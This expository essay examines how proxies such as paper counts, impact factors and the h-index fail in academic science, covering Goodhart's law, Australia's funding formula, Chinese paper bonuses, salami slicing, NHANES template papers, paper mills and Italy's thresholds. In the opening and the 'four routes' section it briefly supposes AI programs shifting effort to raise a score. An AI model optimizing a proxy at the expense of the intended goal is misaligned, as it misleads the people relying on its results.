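# Metric gaming in academic science as evidence on research directed by proxies

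## How scientists are rewarded through proxies, and how a proxy can fail

Universities, governments and charities pay for scientific research and want it to be true, important, and solid enough for others to build on. They cannot observe those qualities directly, so they reward things they can count, such as how many papers a scientist has published or how often those papers are cited. A proxy is a countable thing that an institution rewards in place of the quality it stands for.

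The usual complaint about proxies is that scientists who need jobs, promotions and grants chase the numbers, and the research suffers. Poor research might also spread without anyone trying to score well, if institutions simply keep, publish or copy whatever scores highest. Making careers more secure would ease the first problem but do little about the second, which comes from the measure itself. Researchers can test the two explanations by comparing scientists whose career prospects differ under the same measure, or by looking at fields where the measure changed but career prospects did not. They can also study systems without careers, such as simulated populations of laboratories or AI programs that run their own experiments.

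### Why institutions count

The value of good research can take a long time to become clear. Peter Higgs published his work on the particle that bears his name in 1964, and physicists detected the particle in 2012. A university deciding whether to make someone a professor cannot wait that long. Even citations take years to accumulate. The historian of science Mario Biagioli estimated, in *Fraud by Numbers* (2020), that judging a new paper by its journal's record avoids a wait of five to eight years for the paper's own record. He describes an article in *Nature* that receives only a handful of citations in two years, although the journal's average would predict about 43. The author may already have the job or the award before anyone could notice the shortfall.

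Promotion committees also have limited expertise. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* (Schimanski, Alperin and colleagues, 2018) reviews the literature on how universities in the United States and Canada promote staff and grant tenure, which is a permanent post. Committee members cannot all know the candidate's field, and they often have many candidates to assess. Committees consult outside experts, but those experts may also judge candidates by how prestigious their publication lists look.

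Counting papers and citations takes little effort, and many people think it curbs favouritism, because a dean who must point to a paper count has less room to promote a friend. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, doubt that the numbers are as neutral as they look, since citations follow social networks and add up many subjective decisions. They collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries, and weighted them by how many researchers each country has. About 92% of the policies use quantitative measures of research output, but 77% also use qualitative ones, such as a written account of a paper's merits, so under the written rules the numbers seldom decide a promotion alone.

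### What they count

The simplest proxy is the publication count, which 61.6% of the policies in that sample include. Schimanski and colleagues cite a survey in which 27% of American geoscience departments had a guideline for the number of papers needed for tenure. The average was 3.7 papers, with a range of one to twelve. At Berkeley, candidates in biostatistics and chemical engineering typically needed three or four papers a year.

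Counting papers rewards output whether or not anyone found it useful. Citation counts, which appear in 27.3% of the policies, are meant to fix this by adding up how often later papers refer to a scientist's work. But one famous paper with fifty co-authors can raise all fifty totals, and review articles, which summarise other people's findings, tend to get more citations than their original content would justify.

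The journal impact factor scores the journal and leaves the article out of it. For 2025 it is:

impact factor = (citations during 2025 to the journal's articles from 2023 and 2024) ÷ (number of articles from 2023 and 2024)

A journal with 200 articles in those two years and 600 citations to them has an impact factor of 3, even if a few articles account for most of the citations. Eugene Garfield devised the measure to help librarians choose which journals to buy, and warned against using it to judge individuals. Universities used it for that anyway. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019), in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations*, searched the promotion documents of 129 American and Canadian universities. The documents mentioned the impact factor, or a close equivalent, at 23% of the universities and at 40% of the research-intensive ones.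 Of the 30 universities that mentioned it, 26 supported its use in at least one document and none prohibited it. These percentages could overstate or understate how often committees use the impact factor, because the documents don't show what committees do in practice.

Some of the rules are mechanical. Schimanski and colleagues quote a mathematician whose university sorted journals into lists by impact factor alone. Publishing in one of the 30 journals on the top list tripled the university's support for the author's research, but none of the 30 was a mathematics journal. Another respondent's department multiplied each person's papers by the impact factors of the journals that printed them, and used the result in hiring and promotion. Impact factors also appear in grant proposals, as Yang noted in *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists should be based on article specific measures*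 (2024), a printed debate in which he defended the impact factor. Grants then become a proxy too, since 79% of the promotion policies that Lim and colleagues collected list research funding as a criterion.

The h-index is the newest of the standard measures. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) as a single number that would reward a broad body of cited work. A scientist's h is the largest number such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 30, 12, 7, 5, 3 and 1 citations has an h of 4, because four papers have at least four citations each but fewer than five have at least five. Their h would still be 4 if the top paper had 3,000 citations instead of 30.

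Hirsch had hiring and promotion in mind from the start. He suggested, with large error bars, that an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure in physics at a major research university, and 18 for a full professorship. He also cautioned that "a single number can never give more than a rough approximation" of a scientist, especially in tenure decisions. The index was informative when it was new. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* (2007) mentions a flurry of early studies, done before many people had reason to aim for a high h, in which h correlated with the judgement of scientists' peers.

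### Significance, power and false positives

In fields that rely on statistical tests, journals also use passing the test as a proxy. A result that passes is usually easier to publish than one that fails, so passing becomes valuable in itself.

The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below the significance threshold, which by convention is usually 0.05. In the survey of promotion policies, for example, 95% of the sampled policies from the Global South relied on quantitative measures, against 84% from the Global North, with a p-value of 0.12. If the two regions relied on numbers equally often, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 12% of the time. Because 0.12 is above the threshold, Lim and colleagues reported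 that the difference was not significant.

A false positive is a significant result for an effect that does not exist, such as p = 0.03 in a trial comparing two identical sugar pills. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. McKiernan and colleagues planned their sample for a power of 0.8 to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between types of university, so a real difference of that size would be significant in four out of five such samples. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If chemists screen 1,000 compounds and 100 of them work, the base rate is 10%.

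At a threshold of 0.05, far more than 5% of significant findings can be false, though people often take the threshold to mean that 5% are. In the compound example, every chemist is honest and runs each test once. With a power of 0.8, tests on the 100 compounds that work give 80 significant results. Tests on the 900 that do not work give 45 more, because 5% of them pass by chance. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false. If the studies are small and power drops to 0.2, only 20 of the working compounds pass while the 45 false positives remain, so the false share rises to 69%.

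Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the result is the same, as when a second laboratory gives the same drug to new patients. If other chemists repeated all 125 significant tests with a power of 0.8, they would replicate about 64 of the 80 true findings and about two of the 45 false ones. The replication rate would be 53% even if no one had committed misconduct.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

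Two social scientists gave their names to the idea that using a measure can spoil it. They had rather different things in mind.

*Whither Now?* (1997) is Charles Goodhart's own account of his time as an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970, he and his colleagues found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in Britain, people's incomes and interest rates. If the relationship held, the Bank could control the amount of money by changing interest rates, and it used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on lending in 1971. Banks then competed hard for large deposits and raised the rates they paid, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, grew far faster than the relationship predicted, although a narrower measure still matched the predictions.

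Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the failure was almost always worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its main indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he turned this into a joke in a footnote. The joke, as worded in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), was that a regularity economists have found in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came from later writers on accountability.

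Steele stresses that such a regularity may be real, but it depends on the institutions in place when economists collect the data, and a policy that relies on it can change those institutions. This fits Goodhart's own explanation, although his critics blamed loose monetary policy instead. In his account, the banks wanted deposits and the borrowers wanted a profit, and nobody had to be trying to make the money figures look larger.

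In the mid-1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, formulated what is now called Campbell's law. It holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the harder people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell was writing about people who very much wanted the figures to look good. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to some of the questions. Some American police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved, and a burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed.

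Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His best comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and few protected the census. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census figures had been little used until shortly before he wrote.

### When one task pays and another does not

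Neither law explains how strong the effect should be or when to expect it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out one mechanism precisely. Their example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would drill the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity and writing.

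Suppose an employer can measure effort on one task, t₁, and cannot measure effort on another, t₂. The employee earns α₁ for each unit of measured performance and nothing extra for t₂, but does some of t₂ anyway, because people take pleasure in work up to a point. Both tasks enter a private cost, C(t₁, t₂), which covers time and fatigue. The employee adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays. Working through that condition gives the effect of a higher reward on the unmeasured task:

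dt₂/dα₁ = −C₁₂ ÷ (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more costly as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ is the amount by which more work on one task raises the cost of more work on the other. The bracket is positive under the standard assumption that extra effort gets steadily harder, so the sign depends on C₁₂ alone. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and a stronger reward for t₁ reduces effort on t₂. For example, if C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, each extra unit of reward adds 4/3 units of effort on the measured task and removes 2/3 of a unit from the unmeasured one, a loss of one unit for every two gained.

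If C₁₂ is negative, the result reverses. For example, a scientist who writes up experiments more often might catch errors in the data sooner, and then paying for papers would also improve the checking. So in this model, whether a metric does harm depends on whether counted and uncounted work compete, which someone has to check case by case.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a stronger result, for a builder renovating a house. Assume that the builder's tasks all draw on one pool of attention, and that the job is worthless without some attention to a quality nobody can measure. Any bonus for the measurable part, such as finishing on time, then leads the builder to neglect the rest entirely, so the best simple contract is a flat wage with no bonus. These assumptions are severe, since a hastily checked paper is seldom worth exactly nothing, so the result does not establish that universities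 should pay flat salaries and stop counting papers. A university that paid flat salaries would also still have to decide whom to hire, and if it decided by paper counts, it would still be rewarding scientists through the proxy.

### Four routes to failure

Selecting scientists by a noisy measure rewards luck as well as ability. Suppose differences in scientists' paper counts come half from ability and half from luck. In the simplest statistical model, if a candidate has eight more papers than average, ability probably accounts for only four of the extra papers and luck for the rest. A university that hires the candidates with the most papers will get some able scientists and some lucky ones, and their paper counts will overstate the ability of the group as a whole.

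Students pick up their teachers' habits, but not their luck. If laboratories that run small, quick studies publish more, universities will hire more of their students, who will go on to run small, quick studies. Nobody has to change their behaviour, want a promotion or even know that publications are counted. This route requires only variation in the scores and an institution that keeps the people with high scores.

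Effort can also shift toward what the institution counts, as in the multitask model. For example, a biologist who used to spend Fridays documenting data so that others could reuse them might now spend Fridays writing another manuscript. The extra paper may be sound. This shift requires a learner or decision-maker that changes what it does in response to the reward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that is a person weighing pay against fatigue. A computer program that adjusts itself to raise a score would respond in the same way, so the reward need not involve pay or a career.

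Searching over many attempts works differently, because the quality of each attempt can stay the same. A researcher who tests a useless drug on twenty separate outcomes will, on average, find one significant result at the 0.05 threshold. Reporting that result without the other nineteen misleads readers. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, reported both the test of the gap between South and North that gave a p-value of 0.12 and a second test, built around a difference of five percentage points, that gave 0.0028. A reader who saw only the second would have thought the evidence much stronger.

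This can also happen without a motive. Twenty laboratories could each test the drug once, in good faith, and a journal could accept only the one paper with a significant result. A script that tries every analysis and saves the smallest p-value would produce the same outcome. Several attempts and a rule for keeping the best are enough, though a person who wants a publication has a reason to make more attempts.

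The remaining way a proxy can fail is gaming, which means deliberately raising the proxy without raising what it stands for. Biagioli describes authors who suggested real experts as reviewers for their own manuscripts, supplied fake e-mail addresses for them, and wrote the reviews themselves. He also describes a scientist who invented three co-authors and listed them as working at Caltech. Hirsch foresaw in 2005 that scientists intent on raising their h-index would cite their own papers that were just short of the citations needed to count toward it. The science in many of these cases may be sound, which is why, as Biagioli points out, they fall outside the American government's definition of research misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

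Manipulation is the only one of the four routes that requires intent. Someone has to see that the number can rise without the quality improving, and then set out to raise the number. Among human scientists, that person has something to gain, such as a job, a bonus or a reputation.

A single symptom can have several of these causes. If a field's journals contain suspiciously many p-values just under 0.05, editors may have rejected papers with higher values, researchers may have tried several analyses, or someone may have made up data. Checking whether the excess changed when career incentives or the measure changed helps more than counting the p-values, which cannot distinguish these causes.

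## Paying by the paper: Australia, China and the splitting of studies

In the 1990s Australia started paying its universities partly by the number of papers they published. The rule did not apply to the country's hospitals and government laboratories, whose scientists also published and had careers to advance. Comparing the two groups helps show the effect of tying funding to paper counts.

### Australia's formula

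The Australian government gave each university a block grant and earmarked about 5% of it for research. From the early 1990s it used a formula to divide that part among the universities. At first the formula counted only research income from outside sources, and in 1995 the government added research students and publications. Linda Butler of the Australian National University calculated in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004) that each article brought its university A$761 in the 1996 round. By 2002, when formulas distributed far more of the research budget, an article brought A$3,307 and a book five times that. An article in *Nature* earned the same amount as one in any other peer-reviewed journal.

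Publications had a weight of only 12.5% in the main scheme in 1996, so the count determined less than 1% of the block grant. But the incentive could still reach individual researchers. Butler noted in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the people, who had earned it.

To see how academics responded, Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large research database, into quarters by average citations per paper. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

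| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

The universities' share of papers rose in every group of journals, and rose most in the least-cited group. The percentages are relative to each share's starting level, so the doubling in the bottom quarter does not mean that most of the extra papers appeared there.

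Butler looked for other causes. Several former colleges had become universities after 1988, but they supplied less than a third of the extra papers. Staff numbers were rising no faster than before. The jump appeared in every broad field of science, but not in the hospitals, the government agencies or CSIRO, the national research organisation, none of which the formula covered. Scientists there wanted promotions and reputations too, so career pressure alone is a poor explanation for the timing. The comparison isn't perfect, since CSIRO was also putting more effort into winning outside money, which may have reduced its publishing.

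Most likely, researchers shifted their effort as the multitask model describes, and more of them wrote an extra modest paper once it brought in money. Selection may also have contributed, because departments that published more could receive more money for hiring. Butler's figures don't separate the two effects.

In 1999 the government proposed dropping publications from the formula because counting them had probably increased the number of papers and lowered their quality. The vice-chancellors objected and the government backed down. Some universities had come to depend on the funding that publications earned, and one got more than 40% of its main research allocation that way. But Central Queensland University complained that collecting and checking its list of publications cost more than the publications brought in.

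### Whether the research got worse

A university can publish more papers in little-cited journals and still do as much good research as before. Australia became a famous case because its research was said to have lost impact as well. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that the country's share of papers in the ISI index had risen by 25% in a decade. Between 1988 and 1993, its rank for citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth among the countries she compared.

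Publications entered the formula only in 1995, too late for the formula to have caused that fall. But Butler blamed a broader, growing culture of evaluation, in which money followed paper counts both between universities and within them. Some universities may have started counting papers before the government did, in which case her explanation could still hold.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and rejected Butler's conclusion. In their figures, Australia's share of output and the quality of its papers both rose after the new funding began. They added that if such funding affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

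Butler and her critics disagree partly about what to measure. According to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), Butler used relative indicators, which compare Australia with other countries, while her critics pointed to a rise in the average impact of an Australian paper. Both can be right. Suppose papers in Australia and elsewhere average 5 citations at first. If the Australian average rises to 5.5 and the average elsewhere rises to 7, Australian papers are cited more than before, but only about four fifths as often as papers from elsewhere.

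An average can also fall without any paper getting worse. If a country publishes 100 papers with 5 citations each and then adds 50 with 2 each, its total rises from 500 citations to 600 while its average drops from 5 to 4. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how much time and money the extra 50 papers took, which citation counts don't measure. *Science of science*, a 2022 review, raises the opposite problem of how to separate a rise in citations that comes from publishing more from one that comes from better research.

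The dispute goes beyond definitions, because van den Besselaar and colleagues also tried to reconstruct Butler's own data and had trouble seeing the decline there. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (2018) describes the five comments that followed. Butler answered that her critics had misunderstood the Australian context. Diana Hicks, another research policy specialist, asked which year the effect should start from. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two conclusions and asked how researchers could reach such opposite results.

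Hicks's question matters here because the result of a before-and-after comparison can depend on which event an analyst picks as the dividing line. Colleges began merging into the university system in 1988, universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and the funding formula included those publications from 1995.

There is fairly strong evidence that the formula, or the counting that came with it, made Australian universities publish more, especially in little-cited journals. It is still unclear whether their research became worse than it would otherwise have been. Butler's comparison with hospitals and laboratories is about where papers appeared, so it doesn't settle this question.

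Comparing Australia with Norway, whose formula takes the quality of publications into account, has not helped much either. One group of researchers judged that Norway's version worked better, but Van den Besselaar and Sandström replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the group's own evidence contradicted this.

### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities paid the authors directly. The physics department at Nanjing University began around 1990 with $25 a paper, and Nanjing then topped the national list for international papers seven years in a row. Other universities copied the payments. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 bonus policies that 100 universities issued between 1999 and 2016 for the natural sciences, engineering and medicine. Nearly all the policies paid only for papers in the Web of Science, the commercial database that includes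 the Science Citation Index.

The bonus for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. Quan and colleagues put a professor's average salary at about $8,600 a year, so the largest bonus was nearly twenty years' pay. Under most policies, only the first author could claim the bonus.

Unlike Australia's formula, most of these policies took account of the journal. Only 31 paid a flat price, and most of the others set the payment by the journal's impact factor or its rank within its field. In 2016 a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned $43,783 on average, about as much as 45 papers in *PLOS One*, a very large general journal, at $984 each.

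The gap between bonuses for high-ranked and low-ranked journals had been widening. Zhejiang University paid $525 in 2002 for a paper in *Libri*, a low-ranked library science journal, and nothing from 2010 on. Over the same years its bonus for a paper in *Nature* rose from $6,000 to $30,000, and by 2015 it was $45,000. The less prestigious universities paid the most per paper, although they had much smaller budgets.

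One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal between 2004 and 2009 and collected more than half of all the bonuses the university paid. He kept finding new crystal structures in his laboratory and reporting them. The structures may well have been real and useful to somebody, but he seems to have shifted his effort toward work that produced papers quickly. The cash was enough of an incentive without any fear of losing his job.

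The bonuses' effect on Chinese science as a whole is less clear. Quan and colleagues call the policy successful because the country's Web of Science papers grew from 13,134 in 1995 to 232,070 in 2013. But spending on research and development grew from $5 billion to $178 billion over the same years, which would have produced many more papers even without the bonuses. Quan and colleagues did not test whether universities that paid larger bonuses published more.

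In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses tied directly to papers in the Science Citation Index and to stop using counts of such papers as direct grounds for hiring and promotion. There is little evidence on the effect of these rules. The bonus policies that Quan and colleagues collected end in 2016, and the pandemic disrupted publishing everywhere just as the ministries issued them.

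Demand for papers continued after the announcement. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents (doctors in training) at large hospitals in southwest China, in which 46.7% reported buying or selling papers, having others write their papers, or writing papers for others. There is no matching survey from before 2020, so the figure might have been even higher without the policy.

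### One study, three papers

A flat payment per paper also rewards salami slicing, which means dividing one study into several papers when a single paper would have been more informative.

Suppose researchers give 100 people a course on sleeping better, compare them with 100 people who did not take it, and measure everyone's anxiety, mood and fatigue. They can report the three outcomes together or write a paper on each. At Australia's 2002 rate, one paper would earn the university A$3,307 and three would earn it A$9,921, with the same participants and not much more work.

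A bonus that depends on the journal can instead reward keeping a study whole. In 2016 the average Chinese bonus for a paper was $2,938 in *MIS Quarterly*, a leading journal on information systems, and $484 in *Libri*. A study that could appear whole in a journal like *MIS Quarterly* would earn about half as much if it were split into three papers that only journals like *Libri* would accept.

Problems for readers start when somebody pools the results. Suppose the course improved each of the three outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of each estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is √(2/100), or about 0.141. The p-value for each outcome is about 0.16, which is not significant.

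A reader who mistakes the three papers for three separate trials will average them and divide the standard error by √3. That gives 0.082 and a p-value of 0.014, which looks like decent evidence that the course works. But the same 200 people supplied all three outcomes, and people who feel low are often anxious and tired as well. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, the correct calculation is:

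standard error of the average = 0.141 × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

With ρ at 0.7, the standard error is 0.126 and the p-value is 0.11, so the significant result came from treating 200 people as if they were 600.

A careful reader might notice the overlap and still be unable to correct for it, because researchers have no reason to report how anxiety correlates with fatigue in a paper about anxiety. The reader also cannot tell whether the people who became less anxious were the same ones who became less tired. A short table in a single paper could have shown both.

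It is uncertain how common slicing is, partly because it is hard to recognise. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) describe a group that worked on an index of body shape. The group simultaneously submitted two papers to different journals, one linking the index to calcium deposits in the abdominal aorta and the other linking it to cognitive impairment, and both journals accepted. Suchak and colleagues suspect the group wanted to produce as many manuscripts as possible, but the group could answer that heart specialists and neurologists read different journals.

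Large studies that follow thousands of people for decades can't fit into one paper, so a search for papers with the same authors and data would turn up legitimate papers from these studies along with the slices. To call something slicing, a critic has to judge that a single paper, which nobody wrote, would have been more informative. Editors face a similar problem with public data. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* asks how far extracts from the published tables of a worldwide study of disease count as original work.

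Splitting a study is gaming when researchers know they are adding papers without adding information. The habit can also spread by selection, as students pick it up in laboratories with long publication lists.

### Shorter papers and longer author lists

If slicing had become very common, papers should have become shorter and scientists should be publishing more of them. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2019) analyzed more than 120 million papers and found both. Most of the trends were based on a subset of about 22 million papers that had a permanent identifier and at least five references. Page counts were estimated from a second database.

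The average paper had 14.4 pages in 1950, 10.1 in 1990 and 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who started their careers in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, and those who started in 2000 published 4.05. The average number of authors per paper grew from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. Fire and Guestrin interpret these trends as an example of Goodhart's law. In their view, researchers publish more papers in the same time by writing shorter ones with more co-authors.

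The longer author lists may explain most of the extra papers per person. If four scientists who used to write one paper each put all four names on every paper, each of them has four papers, but the total is still four. A study by Fanelli and Larivière, cited by Fire and Guestrin, followed more than 40,000 researchers and found that their publication rate, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen overall and had mostly declined. That is hard to reconcile with a large increase in slicing, although slicing could still be common in particular fields.

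Some researchers game metrics by listing colleagues who did nothing as authors. But large instruments also need large teams, and a paper from the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory lists more than a thousand authors. Author lists have also been growing since the start of the twentieth century, long before anyone devised the impact factor.

Papers may also be getting shorter for reasons other than gaming. Journals may fit more words on a page, and authors can move their methods and extra tables into online supplements. Newer researchers also publish more conference papers, which are often short. Fire and Guestrin found that longer papers received slightly more citations, with a rank correlation of 0.13, which complicates their account. Researchers would have had no obvious reason to cut pages to gain citations, though they might have done so to publish more papers.

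They also report that 72% of papers from 2009 had no citations after five years, excluding self-citations, and suggest that researchers may be publishing more poor papers to raise their totals. But the uncited share had been falling over time, and it was only 26% among papers with at least five references. More seriously, they have no comparison group. In Australia, hospitals outside the formula provided one, but these trends cover all of science at once, so they are consistent with Goodhart's law but a weak test of it.

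Their figures for journal ranks are more convincing as evidence that a proxy has lost its usefulness. By 2016, 51% of journal papers appeared in journals ranked in the top quarter, so publishing in one was no longer unusual. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' ranking, which many universities used for their bonuses, had avoided this by limiting the top group to 5% of the journals in each field.

### Papers from a template

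A scientist who splits a study into several papers still has to run the study first, but public datasets remove that requirement. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 Americans in every two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. The latest round has more than 700 variables.

Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that used the survey to link one predictor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition. They found 341 from about a decade. Journals published around four a year up to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by early October 2024.

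Testing many variables against one another can supply results for thousands of papers. Seven hundred variables make 244,650 pairs, and even if no two were related, testing every pair at the 0.05 threshold would produce about 12,000 significant results. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, warned that enterprising groups could correlate a whole matrix of variables and look for significant results.

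Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant link, to things like muscle mass, blood cadmium or dental health. None of them allowed for the other 27 tests, so Suchak and colleagues asked what would have happened if one group had run them all. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, roughly, multiplies each by:

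(m ÷ k) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

Here m is the number of tests and k is the result's rank. For 28 tests, the sum in the second bracket is about 3.93. The muscle mass paper's p-value of 0.008 tied for fifteenth, so its corrected value is 0.008 × (28 ÷ 15) × 3.93, or 0.059, just above the threshold. Only 13 of the 28 links stayed below the threshold after correction.

The other 15 are not necessarily false, and this is a strict correction. But 28 is the lowest plausible number of tests, since it leaves out every analysis that found nothing and never became a paper.

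Some authors also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, four used all the survey years available. Two of the others linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. The authors may have had good reasons, or they may have tried several periods and kept the one with the best results, but readers can't tell which from the published papers.

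This is the route of searching over many attempts, which can work without a motive, but somebody must have had a motive for producing so many more papers so suddenly. Two of the 25 papers published up to 2020 had a primary author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 published from 2021 to 2024. Suchak and colleagues suggest that incentives in China may be responsible, or that a few small groups learned to turn the survey into papers very quickly. The growth came after the ministries had told universities to stop paying for papers.

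### Paper mills and language models

Some template papers may come from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated manuscripts and sell scientists the manuscripts or places on their author lists. Some publishers estimate that up to one in seven manuscripts they receive probably came from a mill. Richardson and colleagues looked for evidence of how paper mills operate.

*PLOS One* names the editor who handled each article, so the researchers could test whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted more articles that the journal later retracted, or that readers criticised on the website PubPeer, than chance would explain. They flagged 45 people, counting both these editors and people whose own submissions went to them unusually often. The 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, and more than half had also written articles that the journal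 retracted.

Richardson and colleagues also followed a company called ARDA, which listed journals in which it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of them, a journal on HIV care, had printed an article about roasting hazelnuts. When Scopus, a rival to the Web of Science, dropped a group of these journals from its index, ARDA took them off its website and added new ones. Many universities use indexing as a proxy and give credit only for papers in indexed journals, so ARDA's customers had little reason to pay for publication in a journal that had been dropped.

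Buying a paper is the plainest form of gaming. Money is enough to motivate the sellers, but they would have few customers if nobody's degree, job or promotion depended on having papers.

In Richardson and colleagues' data, the number of suspected paper-mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubles every 15 years. Investigators also look much harder for fraud now, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently been detected.

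Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier to write a paper from a template. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the surge in papers using 36 health and biomedical datasets. They forecast publication counts from the 2014 to 2022 trend, when such tools had little influence. Counts for nine datasets, including NHANES, clearly exceeded the forecast. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, up from 7,655 in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Genomics papers, which Spick and colleagues used as a control, increased only 1.4-fold over the same three years.

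The titles also became more alike. In 2022, 20% of papers using an American database of death records and other health statistics had "trends" in the title, compared with 69% in 2025. Most of the growth in the number of papers came from China, but the number of papers from the United States using TriNetX, a collection of patient records, also rose, from 205 to 1,309.

The main evidence against language models is timing. Some of the growth is probably legitimate, since UK Biobank, one of the nine datasets, released a lot of new data in these years. Spick and colleagues also say they can't distinguish mills from individual researchers who each use a language model to write a few more papers. The distinction matters because closing the mills would not stop the individuals.

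Publishers have started to act on the template itself. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies that use only NHANES, without additional research. NHANES papers departed from their earlier trend in 2023, and papers on the American register of drug side effects did so in 2024. The largest jumps for TriNetX and the death records came in 2025, so researchers whose NHANES papers are turned away have plenty of other data to use.

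## Citations and the h-index: Italy's promotion rule and the trade in citations

Scientists can inflate their citation counts by citing themselves, demanding citations from others or buying them, and a handful can be enough to change a scientist's score. This weakens the advantage that citation counts should have over paper counts, which is that they depend on other scientists choosing to cite the work.

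### Five well-placed citations

A scientist whose six papers have 12, 9, 7, 5, 5 and 3 citations has an h-index of 5, because five papers have at least five citations each and the sixth has only three. To reach 6, the scientist needs one more citation for each of the two papers with five, and three more for the paper with three.

Three new papers can supply all five citations if each cites the weakest paper and one also cites the other two papers that need citations. The scientist's total rises 12%, from 41 citations to 46, while h rises 20%, from 5 to 6. If all five citations had gone to the most-cited paper instead, h would have stayed at 5.

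Raising the h-index further takes more citations. Reaching 7 requires another ten, seven of them to a seventh paper that starts with none. Placing citations can therefore easily lift a researcher over a threshold one point away, but it is a slow way to build a high h-index.

### Italy's thresholds

Italian universities had long faced complaints of favouritism in appointing professors. A 2010 law required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to first win a national accreditation. In the sciences and engineering, candidates normally had to exceed thresholds on two of three indicators: journal articles, citations and the h-index. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich explain in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019) that each threshold was at first the median for professors who already held the rank, and that self-citations counted. A committee of five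 then judged the candidates who passed this stage.

Only one of the three indicators did not depend on citations, so every candidate had to pass at least one that did. In a field where the median h-index was 5, the scientist would have missed the h-index threshold with 41 citations and passed it with 46, ignoring an adjustment for the age of the papers.

If scientists responded by citing themselves and their colleagues, more of the citations to Italian papers should have come from Italy. Baccini and colleagues measured this with an indicator they call inwardness:

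inwardness = 100 × (citations from papers that share a country with the cited paper) ÷ (all citations to the country's papers)

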